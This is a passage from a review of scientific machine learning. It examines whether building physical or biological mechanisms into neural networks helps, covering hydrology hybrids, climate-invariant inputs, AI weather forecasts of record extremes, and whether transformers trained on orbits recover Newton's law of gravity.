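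Two recent studies also found that biological content helps. *Gene Ontology-Guided Hierarchical Spatial Gene Expression Prediction from Histopathology Images* (2026) predicts the activity of genes from images of tissue, using a standard hierarchy of gene functions. Replacing this hierarchy with a random one lowered the correlation with measured activity by 0.027 on average. *VANDAM* (2026) gives a DNA model a list of molecular properties for each position in a sequence. Replacing these lists with random numbers lowered the average ranking score over eight tasks by 3.9 points out of 100. The method also trains the model to predict properties of whole regions, and shuffling those properties during pre-training lowered the score by 4.7 points.

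*VANDAM*'s results may differ from the pathway results because it adds facts about each position that the model would otherwise have to learn. Pathway wiring only determines which genes the first layer combines, and later layers can recombine them. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in their data and tasks.

### What makes Hamiltonian networks accurate

Instead of replacing a mechanism, researchers can take it apart and test each piece. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did this for a well-known kind of physics-based network. Physicists can describe many mechanical systems by a single function, the Hamiltonian H(q, p), which gives the energy at position q and momentum p. The motion follows from it:

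dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Energy stays constant because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

A Hamiltonian neural network learns the Hamiltonian, H, and computes the motion from Hamilton's equations. A neural ODE is less constrained and learns the rates of change directly. Hamiltonian networks usually predict motion much better, and researchers commonly credited this to energy conservation. Gruver and colleagues compared the two on simulated pendulums, with predictions 20 times as long as the training examples.

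Energy conservation did not explain the difference. In the experiments, a Hamiltonian network and a neural ODE with the same prediction error conserved the true energy about equally well. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which may not be the true one. If the slope of that function is wrong by 0.01 in one direction, the predicted motion is nearly right at every moment, but the energy error adds up to 1 over a distance of 100 in that direction.

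Another candidate was symplecticity, a property of every Hamiltonian system. For a system with one position and one momentum, it means that a patch of nearby starting states keeps its area as the states move. Gruver and colleagues penalised a neural ODE for violating symplecticity, and the model's long predictions barely improved.

Most of the advantage came from a much simpler fact, that velocity is the rate of change of position. A model that includes this fact has to learn only the acceleration A:

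dq/dt = v
dv/dt = A(q, v).

With this structure, a neural ODE matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. A gap remained for pendulums described by their joint angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the one for acceleration. The gap disappeared for pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates. The explanation does not cover every case, since a plain neural ODE did best on two other systems.

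The extra structure hurt performance where energy is not conserved. On simulated walking robots, which use motors and touch the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs, and neural ODEs with the velocity rule did best.

Physical knowledge helped in these experiments, but the conservation law that had received the credit did not. Conservation may matter more in long molecular simulations, where Bigi and colleagues found that non-conservative forces cause instabilities. More specific physics can also help. In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) agree that Hamiltonian structure does not guarantee an accurate energy function. They split the energy into separate terms for the interactions between parts of the system, which made long predictions more accurate and the model more reliable at energy levels absent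 from the training data.

### What hybrids still offer

Supporters can defend hybrid models on the ground that they also estimate quantities they were not trained on, but a realistic mechanism made little difference to one such estimate. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store in three hybrids with independent estimates of soil moisture. The median correlation was 0.86 for the realistic hybrid, 0.82 for the bucket hybrid and 0.85 for the nonsense one. They attribute the similarity to rainfall and evaporation, which largely determine soil moisture and enter all three models.

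Feng and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 for evaporation would therefore be more convincing alongside the figure for a nonsense model. A plain LSTM can also provide such estimates. In another study, a simple model trained to read soil moisture from an LSTM's internal states reached a correlation of 0.90. That method needs some soil moisture data for training, while a hybrid needs none. But the label on a hybrid's store can mislead if the network has changed what the store does. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (2026), Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues warn that networks overwrite the prescribed structure "silently", and that claiming interpretability without checking for this is "risky at best".

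A second reply is that sparsity is useful whatever its source. Studies of disease often have thousands of genes and few patients, and a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to fit noise. This is a good reason to use sparse networks, but not evidence for building in biology. Caranzano and colleagues recommend that developers choose the degree of sparsity by testing, like any other setting. Random wiring also doesn't particularly protect against shortcuts, because it ignores which genes cause the disease.

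The most direct remedy is to restrict what the network can change, because the bypass described above needs a soil capacity that varies from day to day. With the capacity fixed at 80 mm and β at 2, the share of incoming water that passes through falls to (60/80)², or 0.56, when the soil dries to 60 mm, so the soil again holds back almost half.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues tested a realistic hybrid in which only β could vary. It scored slightly higher than the model with fixed parameters, but lower than the hybrid in which all eight parameters could vary. Its entropy was also higher than that hybrid's, because the network had to make every correction through a single parameter. The range of β also has to be narrow, because a freely varying β can still produce almost any share, as in Feng and colleagues' model.

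Adding flexibility elsewhere in the model can also cancel the benefit of such limits. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues kept the parameters for draining the stores constant over time but ran 16 copies of HBV in parallel, which gave the model other ways to fit the data. Training a nonsense model under the same limits would show how much freedom remains. If the limits work, it should score well below the realistic model.

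## Does built-in structure help outside the training conditions?

Most of the comparisons above tested models on the same basins, patients or datasets used for training. Such tests are unlikely to show the benefit of a true mechanism, because a false one can often fit the same conditions just as well. Testing under conditions that differ from training is fairer. Climate scientists, weather forecasters and hydrologists have all tried this, and the clearest success came from changing a network's inputs but not its architecture or training objective.

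### Networks in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 km wide, much wider than a storm cloud. They therefore need a rule for how much the clouds, radiation and turbulence inside a column heat and moisten the air at each height. A network can learn this rule from detailed simulations, but it must then work in a future climate nobody has observed.

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Beucler, Gentine and colleagues trained such networks on simulations of an ocean-covered planet. A network trained in a cold climate had a mean squared error of 172 there and 2,167 in a climate 8 °C warmer. A network trained in the warmer climate had an error of 363 there, so the greater difficulty of predicting that climate explains only a small part of the rise. Linear regression trained in the cold climate had an error of 759 in the warm one, so the more flexible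 network extrapolated worse.

Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier network that obeyed conservation laws to within rounding error but still made large errors in a warmer climate. As in the tank example, these laws don't determine how the total is divided among the outputs.

### Three better inputs

Beucler and colleagues instead replaced three of the network's inputs with quantities that change little as the climate warms. The first input replaced was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Warm air can hold more vapour. At sea level, the limit is about 10.5 grams at 15 °C and 17.5 grams at 23 °C, so air at 80% of the limit contains 8.4 grams at 15 °C and 14 grams at 23 °C. Training data from 15 °C includes no examples with 14 grams, but many at 80% of the limit. The researchers therefore used relative humidity, which expresses vapour as a fraction of the limit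 and mostly stays between 0 and 1 in any climate.

The second input was the temperature at each height. They replaced it with the buoyancy of an imagined parcel of air that rises from near the surface without mixing with the air around it. In simplified form,

B = g (T_parcel − T_air)/T_air,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and temperatures are in kelvin. If the parcel is at 302 K and the surrounding air at 300 K, B is 0.065 m/s². If both warm by 8 degrees, B is 0.064. The temperatures are new to the network, but the buoyancy is not. Buoyancy is also closer to the cause of storms, which form when rising air is lighter than its surroundings.

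The third input was the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. Over an ocean it is roughly

flux = constant × air density × wind speed × (q_max − q),

where q is the specific humidity near the surface and q_max is its limit. The term in brackets grows with warming. Dividing the flux by it leaves a quantity that depends mainly on wind and air density, which change much less. This works less well over land, where evaporation does not follow the same formula.

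With all three replacements, the error in the warm climate fell from 2,167 to 422, close to the 363 for the network trained in that climate. The error in the cold climate did not rise. Most of the improvement in the tropics came from relative humidity alone. Beucler and colleagues chose the new variables using a climate only 4 °C warmer than the cold one, so the result at 8 °C was a separate test.

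The new inputs may also have removed a shortcut. In the original network, humidity in the upper atmosphere affected the predicted moistening lower down. Beucler and colleagues suspect that this reflected correlations between heights rather than causation. With the new inputs, the predictions depended mostly on conditions near the height being predicted. This approach has the same aim as the causal methods described earlier, but its variables were chosen using physics.

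The replacements worked less reliably when something other than temperature changed between training and testing. The table gives errors for several pairs of training and test conditions, some of which include a simulated Earth with continents.

| Training and test conditions | Network, original inputs | Network, new inputs | Linear regression, original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet to warm ocean planet | 2,167 | 422 | 759 |
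| Cold Earth to warm Earth | 709 | 292 | 508 |
| Cold ocean planet to cold Earth | 1,098 | 297 | 242 |
| Warm ocean planet to warm Earth | 1,354 | 1,241 | 507 |
| Cold Earth to cold ocean planet | 247 | 312 | 299 |

The new inputs helped greatly in both tests of warming. In the three tests that added or removed continents, they helped in one, made little difference in another and did slight harm in the third. This agrees with the blood glucose experiments, in which built-in knowledge helped when it concerned the relation that was misleading the model. Standard methods against overfitting reduced the 1,241 to 567, which was still above the figure for linear regression. All these tests compared predictions with simulations one column at a time. Inside a running climate model, the network's errors would affect its later inputs and could build up.

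### Learning the variables instead

Finding good variables by hand takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, had a network find them. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each height into three numbers. A decoder reconstructs the original inputs from all three, and a predictor uses only two of them to estimate the effects of clouds and rain. Training minimises

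L = (1 − a − b) · reconstruction error + a · prediction error + b · distance,

where the distance measures how differently the predictor's two numbers are distributed in the present climate and in one 4 °C warmer. To compute it for one number, the software sorts the values from each climate and averages the gaps between them. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 in one climate and 3, 4 and 5 in the other, the distance is 2. The third number can differ between climates, so the decoder can still reconstruct inputs that really have changed.

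The table gives the share of variation that each method explained, averaged over all the outputs.

| Inputs to the predictor | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original variables | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Variables learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned variables performed better than the hand-made ones, although the hand-made ones gave the most consistent results across random starting weights. CERA also needed more data, since its training included temperatures and humidities from the warmer climate, though not the corresponding cloud effects. Climate models can supply such inputs, but the developers of a medical model may have no records from the next hospital that uses it.

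Even with those records, matching distributions would not remove every shortcut. In the drug example, suppose that a third of the patients at each hospital are in intensive care. The ward label then has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the distance between the two distributions is zero, even though the label's relation to the drug concentration has changed. The method suits clouds because similar air behaves similarly in both climates. That assumption cannot be tested during training, because the training objective includes no outputs from the warmer climate.

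### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting allows a comparison between full physical models and learned ones. Traditional models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now often forecast better on average. They still depend partly on physics, since their main training dataset, ERA5, combines observations with a physical model, and most of them start each forecast from a similar combination.

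Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether the AI models keep their lead in unprecedented weather. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record as a value beyond anything observed at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately.

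The AI models mostly did better than HRES over all weather, but HRES did better on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast length. The AI models also fell further short the more a record exceeded the previous one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme values in the training data, while physical principles let HRES go beyond them. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

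However, a growing shortfall is not by itself evidence of a cap, because training pushes these AI models towards something like the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that today's weather makes temperatures of 36, 38, 40 and 42 °C equally likely three days from now. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C. This forecast is 2 degrees too low on average on days that reach at least 40 °C and 3 degrees too low on days that reach 42 °C, so the shortfall grows even though the forecast is based on the exact odds.

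Scoring only the hot days also rewards exaggerated forecasts. On days that reach at least 40, a forecaster who always predicts 41 has an average squared error of 1, compared with 5 for the forecast of 39. Over all days, the error is 9 for the forecast of 41 and 5 for the forecast of 39. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and added other tests, including one limited to cases where both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still performed better.

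### The ranking depends on the score

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several scores on the same forecasts for 2022. Zhongwei Zhang also led the earlier study. The table shows how the models did on heat records.

| Model | Records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms | Predicted records per actual record |
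|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES caught more records partly because it predicted so many. It generally ranked first on a score that covered only records that occurred, but at longer forecast lengths it did much worse than all the AI models on a score that also counted false alarms. The second score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

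Biegert and colleagues also corrected each model's systematic errors statistically before scoring it. After this correction, HRES no longer led consistently, and the four models contained roughly the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a similar correction and found that the AI models had more potential in most cases. These results weaken the claim that only a model with physical equations can anticipate a record. Still, a warning service that considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm might reasonably prefer the uncorrected HRES forecasts.

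### Forecasting the odds

Weather services avoid the averaging problem by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. Newer AI models produce ensembles too, but Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on forecasts for 2022. Two AI ensembles predicted record heat better than the European Centre's physical ensemble at every forecast length. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

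A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. Most of its complete misses therefore came from forecasts that were too cool or too similar to one another, rather than from an inability to represent extreme heat. The AI ensembles still had better overall scores. In three-day forecasts of records, they scored 21% and 24% better than the uncorrected physical ensemble, while the corrected version scored 14% better.

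Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked at temperatures well past the old records. In forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble at the level of the record. Their advantage grew to 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it, where the standard deviation is that of the monthly maximum from year to year. If AI forecasts had a firm cap, we would expect their advantage to shrink.

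But only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred, and the physical ensemble had predicted about eight times as many. The AI ensembles did better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and three of the four scored worse than the physical ensemble on the 28 actual cases. The results for cold are more convincing, because there were 203 cases equally far beyond the old records and all four AI ensembles did better on them. For wind, one AI ensemble was worse than the physical ensemble throughout, and two others no longer outperformed it on the most extreme cases in longer forecasts.

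The results also depend on which dataset is used as the reference. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022, but only 317,268 of these were also records in the European Centre's operational data. Their AI ensembles had been trained partly on the operational data, and they lost much of their lead when ERA5 was the reference. The networks had apparently learned features of one dataset, much as Frame and colleagues' networks learned the bias in a rainfall product. The AI ensembles again predicted records better, by 7% and 10% three days ahead, when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent reference.

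The recent studies therefore don't show that AI models generally fail beyond the historical record, or that they can extrapolate to all conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather that a global model has learned from elsewhere. For example, heat that is new to London may be ordinary in Madrid. Such a record is a much milder shift than a climate 8 °C warmer, in which much of the tropics was hotter than anything in the training data.

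### Accuracy without physical behaviour

AI weather models can forecast well while behaving in ways that no physical model would. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to run the weather backwards. It made useful estimates up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward-running counterpart made useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. Physical equations break down quickly when run backwards, because reversing processes such as friction makes small errors grow explosively. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow rapidly and eventually limit how far ahead anyone can forecast.

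Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the usual effect of these motions on larger weather patterns, but not the errors that grow from them. When the researchers ran Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour instead of 24, disturbances grew more like they do in a physical model, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. The more realistic behaviour did not bring better forecasts, though some of the loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps.

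Studies cited by Biegert and colleagues found that AI models without built-in equations also predicted hurricanes' paths well but tended to underestimate the storms' strength.

### Floods larger than any in training

In Frame and colleagues' test on rare floods, forcing a network to conserve mass made it slightly worse. A hybrid contains much more hydrology than mass balance, so it might extrapolate better. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (2025), using Feng and colleagues' hybrid, which joins a network to the HBV equations. They trained it on 531 American basins, using only years in which every flood was smaller than the size reached about once in five years, and tested it on years with larger floods.

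Over the whole test period, the median Nash–Sutcliffe score was 0.75 for an LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. For floods expected less than once in 25 years, the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than the variation between random starting weights. The hybrid had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases, but no model did well, with typical errors close to 60% of the peak for floods expected once a century or less often.

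The LSTM did have a cap of the kind that Zhang and colleagues suspected in weather models. Its predicted flow is a weighted sum of internal values hᵢ, each between −1 and 1, so

flow = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ ≤ b + Σ |wᵢ|.

No amount of rain can raise the prediction above this limit. In the experiment the limit was 83.9 mm a day and the highest prediction was 78.9 mm, while a few of the real floods exceeded 200 mm. In a group of basins in the Pacific Northwest, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found floods above the limit in seven of the ten with the highest errors. Removing large floods from the training data had lowered the limit, so the problem would be smaller in practice, but every LSTM with this kind of output has such a limit.

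The hybrid has no such limit, because its stores can hold any amount of water and must eventually release or evaporate it. It still underestimated the largest floods, partly because HBV sends all rain through its stores and has no fast route for a cloudburst. The network adjusted HBV's soil parameter β to make up for this, but β reached the end of its permitted range. The hybrid generally did worse than the LSTM in dry basins, where short, intense rain often causes the floods. For some floods, recorded rainfall was also lower than recorded river flow, which a model that conserves water cannot easily reproduce.

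The same equations removed one obstacle to extrapolation but added others. Yang and colleagues' later hybrid, which did better than LSTMs on the rarest floods, included a fast route for rain that cannot soak into the ground.

### Testing the response instead of the score

A good streamflow score is weak evidence that a model would respond correctly to new conditions. *HydroTuring* showed this with two simple models fitted to the same artificial streamflow record. One conserved water and had a Nash–Sutcliffe score of 0.97. The other was deliberately broken, with an unreported loss of 15% of its water, and still scored 0.93.

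Their benchmark, released in November 2026, uses 37 probes. Each one generates artificial weather, often changes one feature of it, and checks whether the model responds within physical limits. For example, if the air warms and rainfall stays the same, runoff must fall, and the river must not respond to a storm before the storm arrives. Twenty-four of the probes concern the conservation of mass, seven energy and six momentum.

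The developers ran 32 models, three of which were physically exact references that passed every probe they could take. The 22 process-based models passed 76% of their scored probes, and the seven AI-based models passed 74%. This comparison provides little evidence about models without physics, because six of the seven AI-based models have physics built in. One is a hybrid based on HBV, and the other five are versions of a mass-conserving network saved at different stages of training. The only purely learned model, the flood-forecasting LSTM described earlier, passed five of its 11 probes. The other six AI-based models passed 93 of 122, or 76%, the same rate as the process-based models. This suggests that models combining learning with physics are about as consistent as traditional ones.

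A network built to obey one physical law can still behave unphysically in other ways. All five versions of the mass-conserving network conserved water to within 0.001% of the rain, yet each failed between two and six other probes. In one version, doubling a storm increased the runoff by more than the amount of rain added. An early version failed two probes and a much later one failed six, so further training did not make the network's behaviour more physical.

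The HBV hybrid passed the probes for extreme rain and for warming, both of which the LSTM failed. This is some evidence that its equations help outside the training conditions. But when precipitation fell as rain instead of snow, its runoff changed by 35% of the amount of rain, seven times the limit. Its results also changed when the developers altered the catchment's size, although the water depth per unit area should have stayed the same. They suspect some learned parameters suited only the original size.

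Models without any learning also missed some effects. In one test, people withdraw 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, and 20 of the 27 models that could be tested this way showed no change.

Almost half of the combinations of model and probe had no result, mostly because the models do not output the necessary quantities. Most of the probes also use a single invented catchment, where a model trained on real rivers may fail because the inputs are unfamiliar, even if it would respond correctly on a real river. The developers plan to replace the invented catchment with real, measured ones, which should help distinguish failures caused by unfamiliar inputs from failures that would also occur on real rivers.

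## Can a general model find the mechanism without being told?

Modellers would not need to build in a mechanism if a general-purpose network could find it by learning to predict. The history of astronomy gives some hope that this is possible. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer also goes from predicting positions to finding the law of force.

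Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, the unit that a language model reads and writes. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next token. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position.

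### The inductive bias probe

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current state, which consists of the masses and the relative position and velocity. A network can predict orbits well without organising what it has learned around this state. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network learns new tasks:

1. The researchers choose the state that they think the network should be using.
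2. They create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state, with a different random rule for each dataset.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. They collect every copy's predictions for the same new inputs.
5. They check whether the copies treat inputs with the same state alike, and inputs with different states differently.

Many rules fit a small dataset, so no single prediction is right or wrong, and what matters is the pattern across copies. Suppose two Othello games reach the same board by different moves, and four copies predict 1, 0, 0, 1 for the first game and 1, 0, 1, 1 for the second. Three of the four copies give both games the same prediction, whereas all four would if they used only the board.

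A planet's state varies continuously, so the researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

### Nonsensical laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

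F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To describe what it had learned, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When applied to the oracle's predictions, it produced the correct law every time. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the specific sines and cosines mean little. They mainly show that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law.

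A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have learned that mass, m₁, from positions. But the researchers included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses on that orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and still got the wrong force law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The hidden mass therefore probably doesn't explain the failure.

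### Succeeding without the mechanism

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained on lists of Othello moves and to networks trained on a simpler domain, where a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a track with five positions. The networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on the track and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the networks' probe scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Mamba-2 is a newer alternative to the transformer.

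| Network | Track: same state treated alike | Track: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

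The networks seem to have learned which moves are legal instead of the full board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). All five kinds of network showed this gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Learning only the legal moves is a shortcut because it is enough for predicting moves but fails on tasks that need the rest of the board.

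A network with a low probe score may still have learned something useful about the board. Training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%, although its Othello probe scores did not improve.

Agents can also succeed without an accurate model of their surroundings. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards although their predictions became inaccurate after a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of one agent that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone. When the agent had learned from images, its performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks.

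### Commercial language models

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them produced formulas such as F ∝ m₁, which do not include distance.

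This is weak evidence about what such models have learned. In the published example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun falls only from 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's, so the force rises by about 11% over the whole record. A model could do fairly well by repeating one of the known values. Newer models have also replaced all three.

### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its developers built in Newton's laws of motion. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that much weaker assumptions may be enough. They traced the transformer's failure to three features of its design.

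The first was the use of bins. The transformer starts with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal values that matches a known quantity. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, the best weighted sum explained only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. A network with such a poor map will struggle to compute a distance, let alone its inverse square. In smaller experiments, the unexplained share was roughly

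1 − R² = 0.52 V^1.33/D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, a map with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to be equally good.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but they let errors accumulate. To predict a long orbit, the model uses each prediction as an input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tried.

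The resulting model predicted orbits well, but in Kepler's way. To encourage Newton's approach instead, Liu and colleagues cut the number of past positions the model could use from 100 to two. They then used linear probes throughout each network to look for the force on the planet and the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The table shows the approximate share of variation in these quantities that the best probes explained.

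| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

### Why two positions are enough

Newton's law of motion is a second-order equation, which means that it sets a planet's acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. Two recent positions give the velocity, so the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

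where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun.

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit at distance 1 from the sun, whose pull causes an acceleration of 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it by 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions needs something equivalent to this force term, but with 100 positions it can instead fit an ellipse and follow it.

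### How much the reply shows

The two studies measured different things. A linear probe shows that a network's internal values contain the force, but not that the network uses it or would apply it to a new task. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to predict forces, so we don't know whether the version with two positions would have passed Vafa and colleagues' tests.

The Newtonian version also predicted long orbits less accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the models by accuracy would therefore have picked the one without the mechanism. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mechanism would help in situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this.

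The researchers assumed far less than the law of gravity. Smooth coordinates and noisy training would suit many physical systems, and are closer to the general methods Sutton recommends than to a built-in equation. But the researchers limited the model to two positions because they knew the law was second-order. The same limit would harm a model of a river fed by melting snow, because two days of weather data do not show how much snow fell over the winter.

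Two positions would not be enough even for all planets. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time around a fixed sun that always had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varies, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls.

Another study recovered the inverse-square form without limiting the number of past positions. Transformers use attention to weight earlier tokens by relevance. In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025) changed attention to ignore tokens with below-average weights and sharpen the differences among the rest. They designed the change for long texts, not for physics. After training on orbits and fine-tuning on forces, their model's predictions gave F = 27.0m₁/r², which has the right form, but the constant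 should be 39.5.

The sun's mass was fixed in this test too. Gao and colleagues list a formula for ordinary attention that is identical to one Vafa and colleagues reported for varying suns, so the comparison may not be fair.

### Does broader training help?

The orbit models learned from orbits alone. Some of the best evidence for broader training comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six large video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Training only compared the models' output with the clips, with no penalty for breaking physical laws.

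A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. A 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing, and this difference accounted for very little of the motion in the training clips. Five of the six models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of motion. When the models started from a single image, only one reproduced it, in three runs out of four.

Li and colleagues also trained two networks from scratch, whereas the large models had already been trained on other videos. On cases similar to the training clips, these networks had about half the error of the best large model, and they too reproduced the slower swing after seeing two seconds of motion. But they failed in unfamiliar scenes. When three objects hung from the ceiling, both networks merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had always been in training. All six large models kept the objects separate.

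The large models also avoided a possible shortcut. Each training clip came with numbers for the lamp's length, which always agreed with the image. When the researchers supplied wrong numbers, the models still timed the swing by the length in the image.

At least one of the two comparison networks was much smaller than the large models, so size may explain part of the difference. One of the video models had broad training and was then retrained on several systems, including a block rocking on the floor, but it still reproduced less than a third of the speed the block suddenly loses when it hits the floor.

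### When more data cannot help

As with the two epidemics described earlier, two mechanisms may fit the data equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1. An attraction that weakens with the square of the distance can produce exactly the same motion as one that grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's. Using a larger model or recording the motion for longer could not show which attraction produced it.

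Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 could distinguish the two laws, because it would accelerate towards the centre eight times as fast under the spring law as under inverse-square gravity. With noisy measurements, the best possible test picks the wrong law 25% of the time after one release and 0.3% of the time after 16. A lack of data from different distances does not explain the transformer's failure on orbits, because many of the planets moved on ellipses and so passed through a range of distances.

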